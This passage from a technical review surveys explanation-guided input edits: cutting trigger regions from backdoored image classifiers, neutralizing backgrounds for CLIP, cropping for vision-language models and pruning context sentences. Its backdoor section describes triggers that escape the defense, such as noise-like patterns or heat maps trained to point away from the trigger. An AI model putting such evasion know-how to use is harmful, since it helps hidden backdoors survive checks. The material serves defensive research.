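| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
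| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

In CIFAR-10 the trigger covered a sixteenth of the image, so a random cut would usually have missed at least part of it unless the cut was very large. The near-total failure of the attacks is therefore good evidence that the heat maps located the triggers. Grad-CAM's task was probably easier here than with Octo, because a single object determined the answer, whereas each item on the kitchen counter shifted the robot's movement by a few millimeters.

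The last two columns show the harm the method does. The system can't tell which pictures contain a trigger, so it cuts something out of every picture. On a clean traffic sign, the region that most supports the answer is likely to be part of the sign. This may be why clean signs lost around 1.5 points, while signs with a trigger ended up with almost normal accuracy, since the cut fell on the trigger instead. These figures are net changes, so the cuts may have spoiled more answers than the figures show. Doan and colleagues limited the damage in advance by choosing the largest cut that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on held-out pictures. Leaving the holes unfilled instead of inpainting them lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

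Other experiments used attacks designed to be harder to stop. Using several triggers, each with its own target class, made almost no difference, and the attacks succeeded 0.04% of the time on average after the repair. The repair was less effective against a trigger meant to work on only 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset, lowering its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. In this attack the model's answer depends on the trigger and the face together, so the heat map may divide its score between them. A larger cut would have stopped more of these attacks but also lowered accuracy.

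Each of these triggers was a visible object in one place, and Doan and colleagues excluded noise-like triggers from their claims. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture would leave no region to cut out. An attacker who knew about the defense could also train the model so that its heat maps highlighted regions away from the trigger. The defense masks the backdoor but doesn't remove it from the weights, whatever the trigger.

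### Removing the background for CLIP

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It can classify pictures without further training by comparing each one with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". On the Waterbirds dataset, it makes many of its errors when the background doesn't suit the bird. The dataset records both the type of bird and the background, so researchers know which pictures have a misleading background.

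In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) began with explanations in the form of attention-based heat maps, which often highlighted water or land instead of the bird. When they then gave CLIP only the background of each picture, its preference between the two descriptions tended to match its preference for the whole picture. The repair uses an outside detector to find the bird and an outside segmenter to trace its outline, rather than using the heat maps to decide what to edit. It then alters the background slightly until it matches every class description about equally well, and puts the original bird back. CLIP's internal representations guide this adjustment, so the method wouldn't work through a service that returned only answers.

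Wu and Cai compared several ways to fill the background around the same bird in Waterbirds. The choice of fill mattered even when the edit was in the right place.

| Background given to CLIP | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Filled with random noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Masked out | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Bird repainted onto a randomly sampled noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
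| Adjusted to match all descriptions equally | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Filling the background with noise was worse than leaving it alone, even though the noise contained no land or water. This resembles the missingness bias described earlier, in which the replacement itself pushes the answer toward one class. Masking the background helped, and balancing it added a further 15 points in the worst group. Balancing in effect measures how the background shifts the answer and cancels that shift. Some of the shift may remain, because CLIP can also respond to the bird and the background in combination.

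On CelebA, where the outside tool outlines the hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.6%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.1%. Smaller versions of CLIP lost more average accuracy. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 41.5% to 50.2%, but average accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, so the repair introduced more errors than it fixed.

*Think Twice* (Lu, Pan and Wang, 2025) finds the object with CLIP alone. CLIP represents a picture as a grid of patches, and the method sorts these into three groups with similar internal values. It then makes three copies of the picture, each showing only one group. CLIP picks the copy that best matches a general description, such as "a photo of a bird", and classifies that copy. The table lists the supplement's results for a small and a very large version of CLIP beside those for the outside segmenter. UrbanCars, the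 new dataset here, shows city and country cars on backgrounds that can be misleading, next to objects such as fire hydrants and cows.

| Dataset | CLIP version | What finds the object | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | Outside segmenter | 45.3% | 71.6% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | Outside segmenter | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | CLIP's own features | 43.7% | 61.8% |
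| Waterbirds | ViT-H/14 | CLIP's own features | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | Outside segmenter | 72.8% | 81.6% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | CLIP's own features | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | ViT-H/14 | CLIP's own features | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/32 | CLIP's own features | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-H/14 | CLIP's own features | 6.8% | 58.8% |

Average accuracy rose in all six tests that used CLIP's own features. The two studies prepared their edited pictures differently, so the table doesn't show whether using an outside segmenter is better. The UrbanCars rows do show a risk of working without one, because the small model's patch groups often failed to separate the car from distractions such as stop signs, and the repair added only 6 points. The very large model separated them more cleanly and gained 52 points. It could recognize the cars before the repair, even though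 it started with a lower score than the small model.

Neither method relies on an explanation of why CLIP gave its original answer. The segmenter uses no information about CLIP's reasons, and the question about "a photo of a bird" locates the bird regardless of what CLIP based its first answer on. Both methods keep the part of the image that should matter and neutralize the rest. This is sensible if someone knows what the task is about, and it avoids having to identify every false cue. The gains are evidence that editing the right region helps, but only weak evidence that a model's explanations are needed to find that region.

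Removing a false cue can still reduce accuracy on some pictures, even with reliable information about where the cue is. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used masks showing the cue's location to remove it from pictures in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. They tested two kinds of network, trained on each dataset and then frozen. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 63.8% on UrbanCars. On pictures where the cue agreed with the correct label, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 98.3% to 90.7% on UrbanCars. Average accuracy fell by nearly three points on both datasets.

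Some of the loss may come from the edit rather than from the absence of the cue. Wang and Lu compared the network's predictions with those for reference pictures made without the cue. After the input edit, the distance between the two was still 36% of its original value on Waterbirds and 41% on UrbanCars. This remaining distance must come from differences between the edited picture and the reference, because a frozen network given the reference picture would produce exactly the reference prediction. A better edit might therefore close some of the gap. Wang and Lu instead interpret the weaker result of input editing as a reason to correct the network's internal values, which worked better in their tests.

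Some false cues are easier to describe in words than to mark in an image. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Bias-to-Text (B2T), which collects captions for the images a model gets wrong and extracts the words that recur. B2T recovered the known background bias in Waterbirds and gender bias in CelebA, and found a previously unreported association between bees and flowers in ImageNet. These keywords describe a set of failures, so they are better suited to designing a fixed rule than a separate edit for each image.

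Kim and colleagues propose using the keywords to name the affected groups when correcting the bias. CLIP takes the class descriptions as part of its input, so an engineer can add the keywords to them. CLIP could then compare a picture with "a photo of a landbird on water" as well as "a photo of a landbird". This leaves the picture intact, so there is no hole to fill. PerceptionCLIP, one of the methods that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, works similarly. It has CLIP infer the setting of each picture, then adds that setting to the class descriptions.

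### When removing one cue makes another matter more

Most of these experiments contain a single known cue, so success is easy to measure but also to overstate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that such tests confirm only that a model avoids cues the researchers already knew about. They don't show that the model has started to use the features that matter for the task.

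Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this problem. Each picture combines a car, a background and an extra object, and the task is to decide whether the car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the extra object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. They trained networks on these pictures and measured how far accuracy dropped when the background, the object or both did not match the car.

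GroupDRO, one of the methods in the paper, uses labels for a false cue to focus training on the group of pictures the network currently handles worst. The table shows its results with labels for only one of the two cues. Last Layer Ensemble is the paper's own method.

| Training method | Drop with mismatched background | Drop with mismatched object | Drop with both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
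| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

A researcher who knew only about the background would have seen a drop of 15 points shrink to 4 and reported a successful repair, even though the drop from a mismatched object had more than doubled. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks rely less on texture, but the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. They suggest that changing the texture left the watermark equally visible or made it stand out more. An input edit that simplified textures could have the same side effect.

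These methods change the weights, so they can truly increase a network's reliance on the cue that remains. An input edit cannot do that to a frozen model, but it can produce the same errors. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why, using a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from each cue. Let s₀ be the strength of the true cue and sⱼ the strength of each false cue that remains. If the true cue is intact, the classifier is right whenever the margin M is above zero:

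M = s₀ + (sum of sⱼ that agree with the label) − (sum of sⱼ that disagree)

Removing a false cue that happens to agree with the label lowers M by the cue's strength sⱼ, so a correct answer becomes wrong if M was above zero but no larger than sⱼ. This is why removing the stronger false cue lowered accuracy in the three-cue toy classifier. M fell from 1.5 to −0.5 on inputs where that cue agreed with the label and the weaker false cue disagreed.

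Alavi retrains the classifier on edited examples, but one part of the result also applies to frozen models. When the classifier is a logistic regression with unlimited data, retraining sets the weight of the removed cue to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Setting that cue to zero in the input has the same effect on the score. In this model, removing more false cues can harm some groups of pictures but never lowers worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO's results on UrbanCars are consistent with this, since the drop with both cues mismatched shrank each time. Alavi also shows that an engineer needn't remove every false cue, because the model classifies every group correctly once the true cue is stronger than all the remaining false cues combined. It therefore makes sense to remove the strongest false cues first.

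Perturbation tests that change one thing at a time can end this process too early. Suppose the true cue has strength 1 and two false cues have strength 0.75 each. If both false cues agree with the label, reversing either one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer doesn't change. Reversing both leaves 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which changes the answer. An engineer who reversed one cue at a time and looked only for changed answers would conclude that neither mattered. BYOVLA measures the size of the change instead, which is more sensitive, but two objects whose individual effects fall just below its threshold could still disturb the robot together.

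The remedies in both papers involve training. Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that weights the layers for each new input. It needs a list of the false cues in advance. Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for edits that change the model's output, has a person check a sample of them, and retrains the model on the edited pictures. With software-generated edits, PEEL improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

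## Cropping and enlarging images where the model already looks

The repairs in the previous section removed something misleading from the picture. A vision-language model can also fail because the object that matters is too small. The repair is then to enlarge part of the picture, and the engineer has to decide which part. ViCrop (Zhang et al., February 2025) chooses it using the model's own attention. Later studies confirm that such crops can work but cast doubt on the usual explanation of why, and ViCrop itself improves some newer models only a little.

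### Small text, human crops and attention

Zhang and colleagues used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They marked by hand where each answer appears, kept the 4,370 questions whose subject occurs only once, and sorted them by how much of the photograph the answer covers. Five models answered each question twice, first with the photograph alone and then with an added close-up of the smallest square around the answer. The results for three of the models are below.

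| Model and input | Answer covers under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, photograph only | 12.1% | 19.6% | 36.3% |
| BLIP-2, with human crop | 55.8% | 52.0% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, photograph only | 39.4% | 47.7% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with human crop | 70.0% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, photograph only | 65.8% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human crop | 75.6% | 81.3% | 71.7% |

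All three models did worst on the smallest text, and the crop helped most there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. The crop probably also helped by showing the model which words to read, since a person had drawn each box around the correct answer. If size were the only obstacle, the crop should have brought small text only up to the level of large text, but with BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, small text ended up well above that level.

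A model might miss small text because it attends to the wrong place, or because it can't make out what is there. To separate these causes, the researchers examined attention maps. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. Just before the model writes the first word of its answer, each layer assigns a weight to each of these 576 patches. The raw weights are hard to interpret, because transformers give some patches a lot of weight whatever the question is, apparently to store information about the whole image. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with relative attention:

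A_rel(x, q) = A(x, q) / A(x, q′)

Here A(x, q) is one layer's attention map for image x and question q, and q′ is the generic instruction "Write a general description of the image." The division is patch by patch. In an invented example, a patch of sky has weight 0.020 under both prompts, while a patch of a shop sign has weight 0.006 for the question and 0.002 for the generic instruction. The sky's relative attention is 1 and the sign's is 3, so the sign ranks higher even though its raw weight for the question is less than a third of the sky's.

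They then divided the total relative attention inside the box around the answer by the average total for all boxes of the same size. A ratio of 1 would mean the model attended to the answer's location no more than average. In most layers of the four open models they examined, the ratio was clearly above 1, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models attend to the right place even when they can't identify what is there. However, the ratio is an average over thousands of photographs, so the strongest attention may still fall elsewhere in many of them.

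### From an attention map to a crop

With LLaVA-1.5, ViCrop turns the map into a crop in five steps:

1. Compute relative attention in one layer, the 14th, which the researchers chose on a small held-out sample from TextVQA.
2. Slide square windows of six sizes over the image, from one to two times the model's input size (336 to 672 pixels per side).
3. For each size, keep the position where the window contains the most relative attention.
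4. Among these six windows, choose the one whose total most exceeds the average total at neighboring positions.
5. Resize the chosen crop to 336 by 336 pixels and add its tokens to those of the full image.

The fourth step is a rule of thumb for size. If a window is far too large or too small for the object, a small shift hardly changes the total. The last step keeps the full image for questions that need it, but doubles the image tokens from 576 to 1,152.

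The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 on all seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | No crop | ViCrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 47.80% | 55.17% |
| V\* | Small objects in large photographs | 42.41% | 62.30% |
| DocVQA | Documents | 15.97% | 19.63% |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 85.27% | 87.25% |
| A-OKVQA | Everyday scenes, with general knowledge | 59.01% | 60.66% |
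| VQAv2 | Everyday scenes | 75.57% | 76.51% |
| GQA | Objects and their relations | 60.48% | 60.97% |

The large gains are on benchmarks with small details. Results on GQA hardly changed, partly because its objects are mostly large. Its photographs are also only 578 pixels wide on average, so even the smallest window covers more than half the width and can't enlarge the image much.

Most of the improvement on V\* is not evidence that LLaVA-1.5 had attended to the right place in its original view. The photographs in V\* average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and the model receives only about a thirtieth of those pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut each photograph into blocks, computed an attention map for each block separately, and joined the maps before choosing a crop. This gave the model a much closer view when it located the object than when it first failed. Without this extra step, accuracy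 reached only 47.64%, a net gain of 10 questions out of 191 instead of 38.

### How much of the gain comes from the attention map

The researchers compared ViCrop with three outside tools on TextVQA. The best of these used SAM to outline every object in a picture, then cropped to the object that CLIP rated most similar to the question. Cropping this way, without the explanation, raised the score by 1.6 points to 49.42%. Using the model's own attention to choose the crop raised it by a further 5.8 points.

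The 5.8 points probably overstate what the attention map contributes, because the methods also differed in how much context they kept. The SAM crops fit tightly around single objects, while ViCrop's windows are at least 336 pixels wide. Also, none of the three outside tools was a text detector, the obvious choice for questions about text. For this task, cropping was a weaker repair than a tool that reads the text itself. In a test that added such a tool's output to the prompt, LLaVA-1.5 scored 59.8% without any crop, more than with ViCrop alone, and 63.95% with both.

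Other explanations of the same model also beat SAM. Weighting attention by its gradients gave 56.06% and didn't require a second run with a generic instruction. Using only the gradient of the answer with respect to the pixels gave 51.67% and doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. The choice of layer mattered little on this benchmark, since averaging relative attention over all layers gave 55.45%.

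ViCrop helped little with questions about counting or relations between objects, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its single window. It also adds a delay, which doesn't grow with the length of the answer. On a graphics processor, choosing the crop with relative attention took 1.16 seconds, about as long as LLaVA-1.5 needs to generate seven tokens, and the SAM version took 3.33 seconds.

### Four accounts of why a zoom works

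It is natural to assume that a zoom works by supplying detail that the model lacked. But a close-up also removes the surroundings and spreads the object over more image tokens. Ge and colleagues found four competing accounts in the literature:

- Shrinking the photograph destroyed the detail, and the crop brings it back.
- The detail survived the shrinking but occupied too few tokens for the model to use.
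- The background distracted the model.
- The tokens already contained the answer, and the zoom only makes the model use them.

Each account suggests a different repair. If the first is right, the system must fetch the original file. If the second is right, it can enlarge the copy it already has. The third calls for masking the background, and the fourth for reusing tokens the model has already computed.

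To choose between the accounts, Ge and colleagues kept the first view of each image fixed and changed only what the model received next. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on V\* and ZoomBench, another set of questions about small details, and tested only the two Qwen models on TextVQA. They reconstructed the exact pixels that reached each model so they could crop either from those pixels or from the original file. They took the object's true location from annotations.

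The study covers 2,753 rescued failures. In each, the model answered wrongly from the full image but correctly when given a close-up of the right region from the original file, and a close-up of a random region did not help. The researchers tried eight kinds of second look on these failures, each paired with a sham that used a random region of the same size. A look counted as a fix only if the model gave the right answer and assigned it a higher probability than all the alternatives combined. The table gives the range across the three models for V\* and ZoomBench images that were reduced to half their pixels or fewer.

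| Second look | Fixed, right region | Fixed, random region |
|---|---|---|
| Region's stored tokens, added to the full image | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| Region's stored tokens alone, in new positions | 13–25% | 7–14% |
| Region's stored tokens alone, in their old positions | 14–27% | 6–16% |
| Received image with the background masked | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| Crop of the received image, not enlarged | 20–27% | 2–4% |
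| Crop of the original, shrunk to the same size | 20–27% | 1–4% |
| Crop of the received image, enlarged | 65–74% | 1–2% |
| Crop of the original, enlarged | 100%, by definition | 0%, by definition |

The first three looks skip the part of the model that encodes images, so they are useful tests but not input-side repairs. The comparison between the fifth and seventh rows is the most informative. Both crops contain the same received pixels, but the enlarged one spreads them over more tokens and fixes about three times as many failures.

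When images were downsampled to about one-seventeenth of their original pixels, enlarging the pixels the model had received fixed 47% to 73% of the rescued failures, while enlarging a random region fixed only 1% to 3%. In one V\* photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could not identify the color of a purple bag, even though the purple was visible in the pixels it had received. It answered correctly only after the researchers enlarged those pixels eightfold per side. In another photograph, the model kept calling a spider on a sail a bird until it received the original pixels.

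Several looks can fix the same failure, so Ge and colleagues also assigned each failure to the least demanding look that fixed it when the sham did not. At 17-fold downsampling, stored tokens alone were enough for 4% to 19% of failures. New pixels were necessary for 23% on V\*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA, averaged over the models. At fourfold downsampling, the shares needing new pixels fell to 12%, 23% and 23%. Each doubling of the downsampling multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by about 1.5.

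Each of the four accounts therefore explains some failures, and the share each explains depends on how much the image has shrunk. Missing detail, the most common account, fails to explain at least half of the failures that cropping fixes, even after severe shrinking. A repair can work when the usual explanation of it is mistaken, so its success is weak evidence for that explanation. The mistake can also lead an engineer to store or transmit large originals when enlarging the small copy would often be enough.

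Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026), in *InCue*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler comparison. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B close-ups of the correct region on V\*, cropped from either the original or the shrunken image. Close-ups from the original raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, or one question in 191. They also found more support for the fourth account. With the older LLaVA-1.5, appending a copy of the region's stored tokens raised accuracy by 12.1%, against 2.3% for appending as many tokens from the whole image. Ge and colleagues saw a much smaller effect from this operation, but they tested newer models and looked only at failures that a full zoom could fix.

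Wu and colleagues also tested the map used to choose the crop in Entropy-Gradient Grounding, a method similar to ViCrop. The method scores each part of the image by how strongly it affects the model's uncertainty about the answer. When they replaced the uncertainty with a random weighting of the model's output scores, unrelated to the answer, the resulting maps produced equally good crops. A successful crop therefore doesn't show that the map was a correct explanation.

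### Does the model really find the right place?

Ge and colleagues used annotated regions, so their main results assume that the location is known. They also asked each model to locate the region it needed from the shrunken image alone. At 17-fold downsampling, finding the region was a bigger obstacle than reading it. The models' boxes covered the center of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. When those boxes replaced the annotated ones, 33% to 78% of the failures that a second look had previously fixed were no longer fixed by any second look.

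This seems to conflict with the finding that attention favors the right place even when the answer is wrong, but the two tests differ. A model may attend to a region and still be unable to give its coordinates on request. The images here were also shrunk more, to 17 times fewer pixels than the originals, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives an average TextVQA photograph with about 7 times fewer. And an attention ratio above 1 requires only a preference for the right region, while a useful crop has to contain it. Neither study shows how often an attention map would have found the target in the most heavily shrunken images.

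### How far to enlarge

Ge and colleagues also varied how much they enlarged the region. On V\* and ZoomBench, the share of failures fixed by enlarging pixels the model had already received rose until the region was about 8 times its original size per side. Reaching 90% of the maximum took an enlargement of 6 to 12 times per side, or 36 to 144 times as many tokens for that region. On TextVQA, the benefit leveled off by 4 times, and the share of failures fixed fell by 16 to 18 points between 8-fold and 32-fold enlargement.

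Enlargement helped even when the crop already contained every original pixel. For images shrunk 17-fold in area, a region returns to its original resolution when each side is enlarged about four times. On V\* and ZoomBench, doubling that size raised the share of failures fixed by another 8 to 27 percentage points, although it added no detail. If any enlargement is allowed, 68% to 94% of the failures can be fixed without new pixels, so the earlier estimate that 23% to 50% need them is an upper limit. But an engineer doesn't know in advance which size will work for a given image, and trying every size would be slow.

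ViCrop's window sizes set a limit of this kind. On an average TextVQA photograph, its smallest window enlarges the text about 2.8 times per side compared with LLaVA-1.5's first view. Text results for the newer models leveled off at fourfold enlargement, so smaller windows might have helped.

Ge and colleagues suggest enlarging the received pixels first and fetching the original only if the model still gives its answer a probability below 0.9. On failures from V\* and ZoomBench at 17-fold downsampling, this rule fetched the original in 36% to 68% of cases and kept 81% to 98% of the rescues. They tested it only on failures that a zoom could fix, so the figures don't include any harm to answers that were already correct.

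### Questions that a crop spoils

In each of Ge and colleagues' tests, the full zoom made between 3 and 53 correct answers wrong, even though the crop always showed the right region. As the resolution of the model's first view increased, the harm stayed fairly steady while the benefit shrank. On 1,000 TextVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 29 correct answers when its first view had 18 times fewer pixels than the original, and 30 when the first view was at full resolution. The number of rescued failures dropped from 237 to 21. A crop is therefore a poor default for images that the model already receives at full resolution. Ge and colleagues set the newly wrong answers aside and did not investigate their causes.

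*LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a crop misleading a model. Asked what is prohibited when driving on a street, the model correctly answered "speeding" from the whole photograph. With an added crop showing a sign that read "SLOW DOWN", it changed its answer to "slow down". The crop was relevant to the question, but it made the sign's text so prominent that the model repeated it.

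LookWise tries to avoid such errors by cropping only when the model is unsure. The model first answers from the full image. If the average probability of the answer's tokens is above a threshold, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it adds a crop and asks the model again. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on A-OKVQA, cropping every image gave 71.96% accuracy, while cropping 32.4% of them gave 73.10% and took less than half the time.

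The time saving is clearer than the accuracy gain. The difference of 1.14 points is about 13 of 1,145 questions, and the researchers selected the threshold that worked best on this benchmark. A fixed threshold of 0.92 gave 72.05%, one more correct answer than cropping everything. On V\*, the selective version also got just one more question right, and it took 78 minutes instead of 64, although it cropped fewer images. When the model is confidently wrong, the system also skips the crop that might have corrected it.

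### The choice of layer and window

ViCrop takes its map from the same layer for every question. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, argue that the best layer depends on the question. Their method, LASER, runs the model with and without the question, subtracts the second attention map from the first, and sets negative values to zero. It then picks the layer where the remaining values are largest, counting only the attention heads (parallel sets of weights within a layer) that react most to the question. For simple questions about whether an object is present, this was usually layer 14, the one ViCrop uses. It was often a later layer for questions that required more reasoning.

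The new maps were better at locating objects. On RefCOCO+, a dataset of described objects with known boxes, the correct box contained 38% of the total in LASER's maps for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 27% for relative attention and 25% for raw attention. On TextVQA, LASER's subtraction with the layer fixed at 14 scored 47.28%, almost the same as ViCrop's 47.04% in these tests. Choosing the layer for each question raised this to 49.34%, so the much better maps improved cropping by only 2.3 points over ViCrop. The full method reached 53.92%, but the last 4.6 points came from changing how the model selects words, which is not an input-side repair.

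The question itself can also cause errors. Shen and colleagues show attention settling on one object when a question names two, such as a ladder and a wagon, or on an adult when the question is about a child. LookWise therefore asks the model to list the objects that the question mentions. It then prompts the model separately for each one, for example with "where is the wagon", and uses the resulting attention maps to crop a region that covers them all. When LookWise cropped every image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 85.86% on V\*, compared with 75.90% for ViCrop. LookWise also uses a wider range of window sizes and a different rule for choosing among them, so the new prompts may account for only part of the ten-point difference. When two objects are far apart, its tight boxes can still lose the context that relates them. ZoomEye, which searches an image region by region, scored 89.01% on V\* but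 took about four times as long as LookWise on the largest images tested.

These studies also show how the original ViCrop performs on models other than LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Benchmark | No crop | ViCrop | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | TextVQA | 65.2% | 68.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT | V\* | 58.1% | 61.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL | TextVQA | 60.4% | 62.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
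| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | V\* | 75.9% | 75.9% | Shen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | HR-Bench, 4K images | 67.5% | 66.4% | Shen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | HR-Bench, 8K images | 58.9% | 64.9% | Shen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full resolution | V\* | 79.1% | 78.0% | Wu and colleagues |

The gains are smaller than the 7 and 20 points on LLaVA-1.5, and three rows show no gain. One likely reason is that these models accept larger images, so there is less lost detail to recover. The results on 8K images fit this explanation, since those images lose the most pixels when resized for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and ViCrop still added six points there.

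Settings that suit one model may also fail on another. Wu and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 576 image tokens and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. ViCrop with its official settings raised the average from 53.7% to 54.7%. With the best attention layer and crop size for each benchmark, the average reached 66.8%. That figure is optimistic because the settings were chosen by their scores on the test questions. It still suggests that the model's attention was useful, but that an engineer would need labeled examples to find the right settings. At full resolution, HiDe, a different attention-based method, raised the model's accuracy on V\* to 91.6%, so cropping can still bring it large gains.

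### Choosing crops by their effect on the answer

An attention map is only an indirect sign that a crop will help. *Learning to Look Again* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GapSight, a method from another group that measures the benefit directly. GapSight tries many crops on training questions with known answers and records how much each crop raises the probability of the correct answer. This is a perturbation test that adds a close-up instead of hiding part of the image. A small network then learns from these records to predict whether and where to crop, using the vision-language model's internal values for the full image. The vision-language model stays frozen.

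The researchers compared GapSight with three other methods on six benchmarks of text, documents, charts and small details. One is an earlier version of ViCrop, from 2023, that uses CLIP to choose the crop, so its results are not evidence about attention maps. The others are Zoom-Refine, which prompts the model to choose a region, and CropVLM, which trains a separate model to choose it.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
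|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 32.8% | 52.3% | 44.7% |
| Zoom-Refine | 35.8% | 54.4% | 46.8% |
| CLIP-guided ViCrop (2023) | 36.1% | 55.8% | 47.4% |
| CropVLM | 36.4% | 57.2% | 50.7% |
| GapSight | 42.6% | 64.3% | 56.0% |

GapSight had the highest average on all three models. It had an advantage on four of the benchmarks because its small network learned from their official training questions. On those four, the researchers also tested InternVL2.5-8B with the network trained on random labels instead of measured benefits. Average accuracy was 58.2% with no crop, 64.0% with random labels and 71.6% with measured benefits, so more than 40% of the gain didn't depend on knowing which crops help.

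On a sample from these four benchmarks, GapSight corrected 107 wrong answers and spoiled 27 right ones. It corrected 44 and spoiled 7 on documents, but corrected only 9 and spoiled 6 on charts. A close-up of a bar in a chart is of little use without the axis that gives its value. GapSight learned to crop less often on charts (35% of questions) than on infographics (76.5%). Its crops are also fairly large, covering nearly a third of the image on average with InternVL2.5-8B.

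The best crop also depends on the model. When Zhu and colleagues gave one model's most helpful crop to another model, the second model gained on average only 44% as much as it did from its own best crop, and much less on charts. An engineer who chooses crops with an open model and sends them to a commercial one should therefore expect to lose part of the gain.

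## Removing and rewording text given to language models

A language model given a question and dozens of documents may answer wrongly even when one sentence in the documents contains the answer. An engineer can delete irrelevant sentences, move the useful document, add hints or reword the question. Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining text, although it doesn't leave a black patch as masking part of a photograph does.

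### Keeping the sentences that influenced the answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, introduce a perturbation test for text and use it to shorten the model's input. The repair has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from the full text, which the software splits into sentences.
2. The software makes many shortened texts, deleting each sentence with a probability of one half.
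3. For each shortened text, it records the probability p that the model would give its original answer.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts this probability from the sentences present.
5. It keeps the sentences with the highest weights, and the model answers again from those alone.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side can take any value, so a sum can fit it more easily than it could fit a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large scores and sets many to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of shortened texts needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In an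 example with 98 sentences, 32 shortened texts were enough.

Deleting sentences at random can reveal influences that deleting them one at a time misses. Suppose two sentences both state the answer, and the left side of the equation equals H if at least one is present and L if both are missing. Deleting either one alone changes nothing. With random deletion, the other copy is missing half the time, so each sentence gets a weight of (H − L)/2. The weight shrinks as copies are added. With m copies, each gets (H − L)/2^(m−1), so each of five copies gets one sixteenth of the full effect. Pruning could then drop all five and keep a less important sentence that appears only once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to become unreliable when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on shortened texts that weren't used to fit it.

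The test of the repair used Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several short documents, while Natural Questions pairs real search queries with whole Wikipedia articles. The repair selected the top 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, keeping the whole document around each one, and the top 8 to 128 on Natural Questions. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose on both datasets. The paper shows these gains only in a chart, without exact figures. The test used 256 shortened texts per question, so the repair takes a great deal of computation, although the runs can happen in parallel.

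Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the pruned text only with the full text. They did not test a sham edit, such as keeping random sentences, or an edit chosen without the explanation, such as keeping the sentences most similar to the question. Either edit might also have improved the answers, so the experiment does not measure how much the explanation contributed to the gain.

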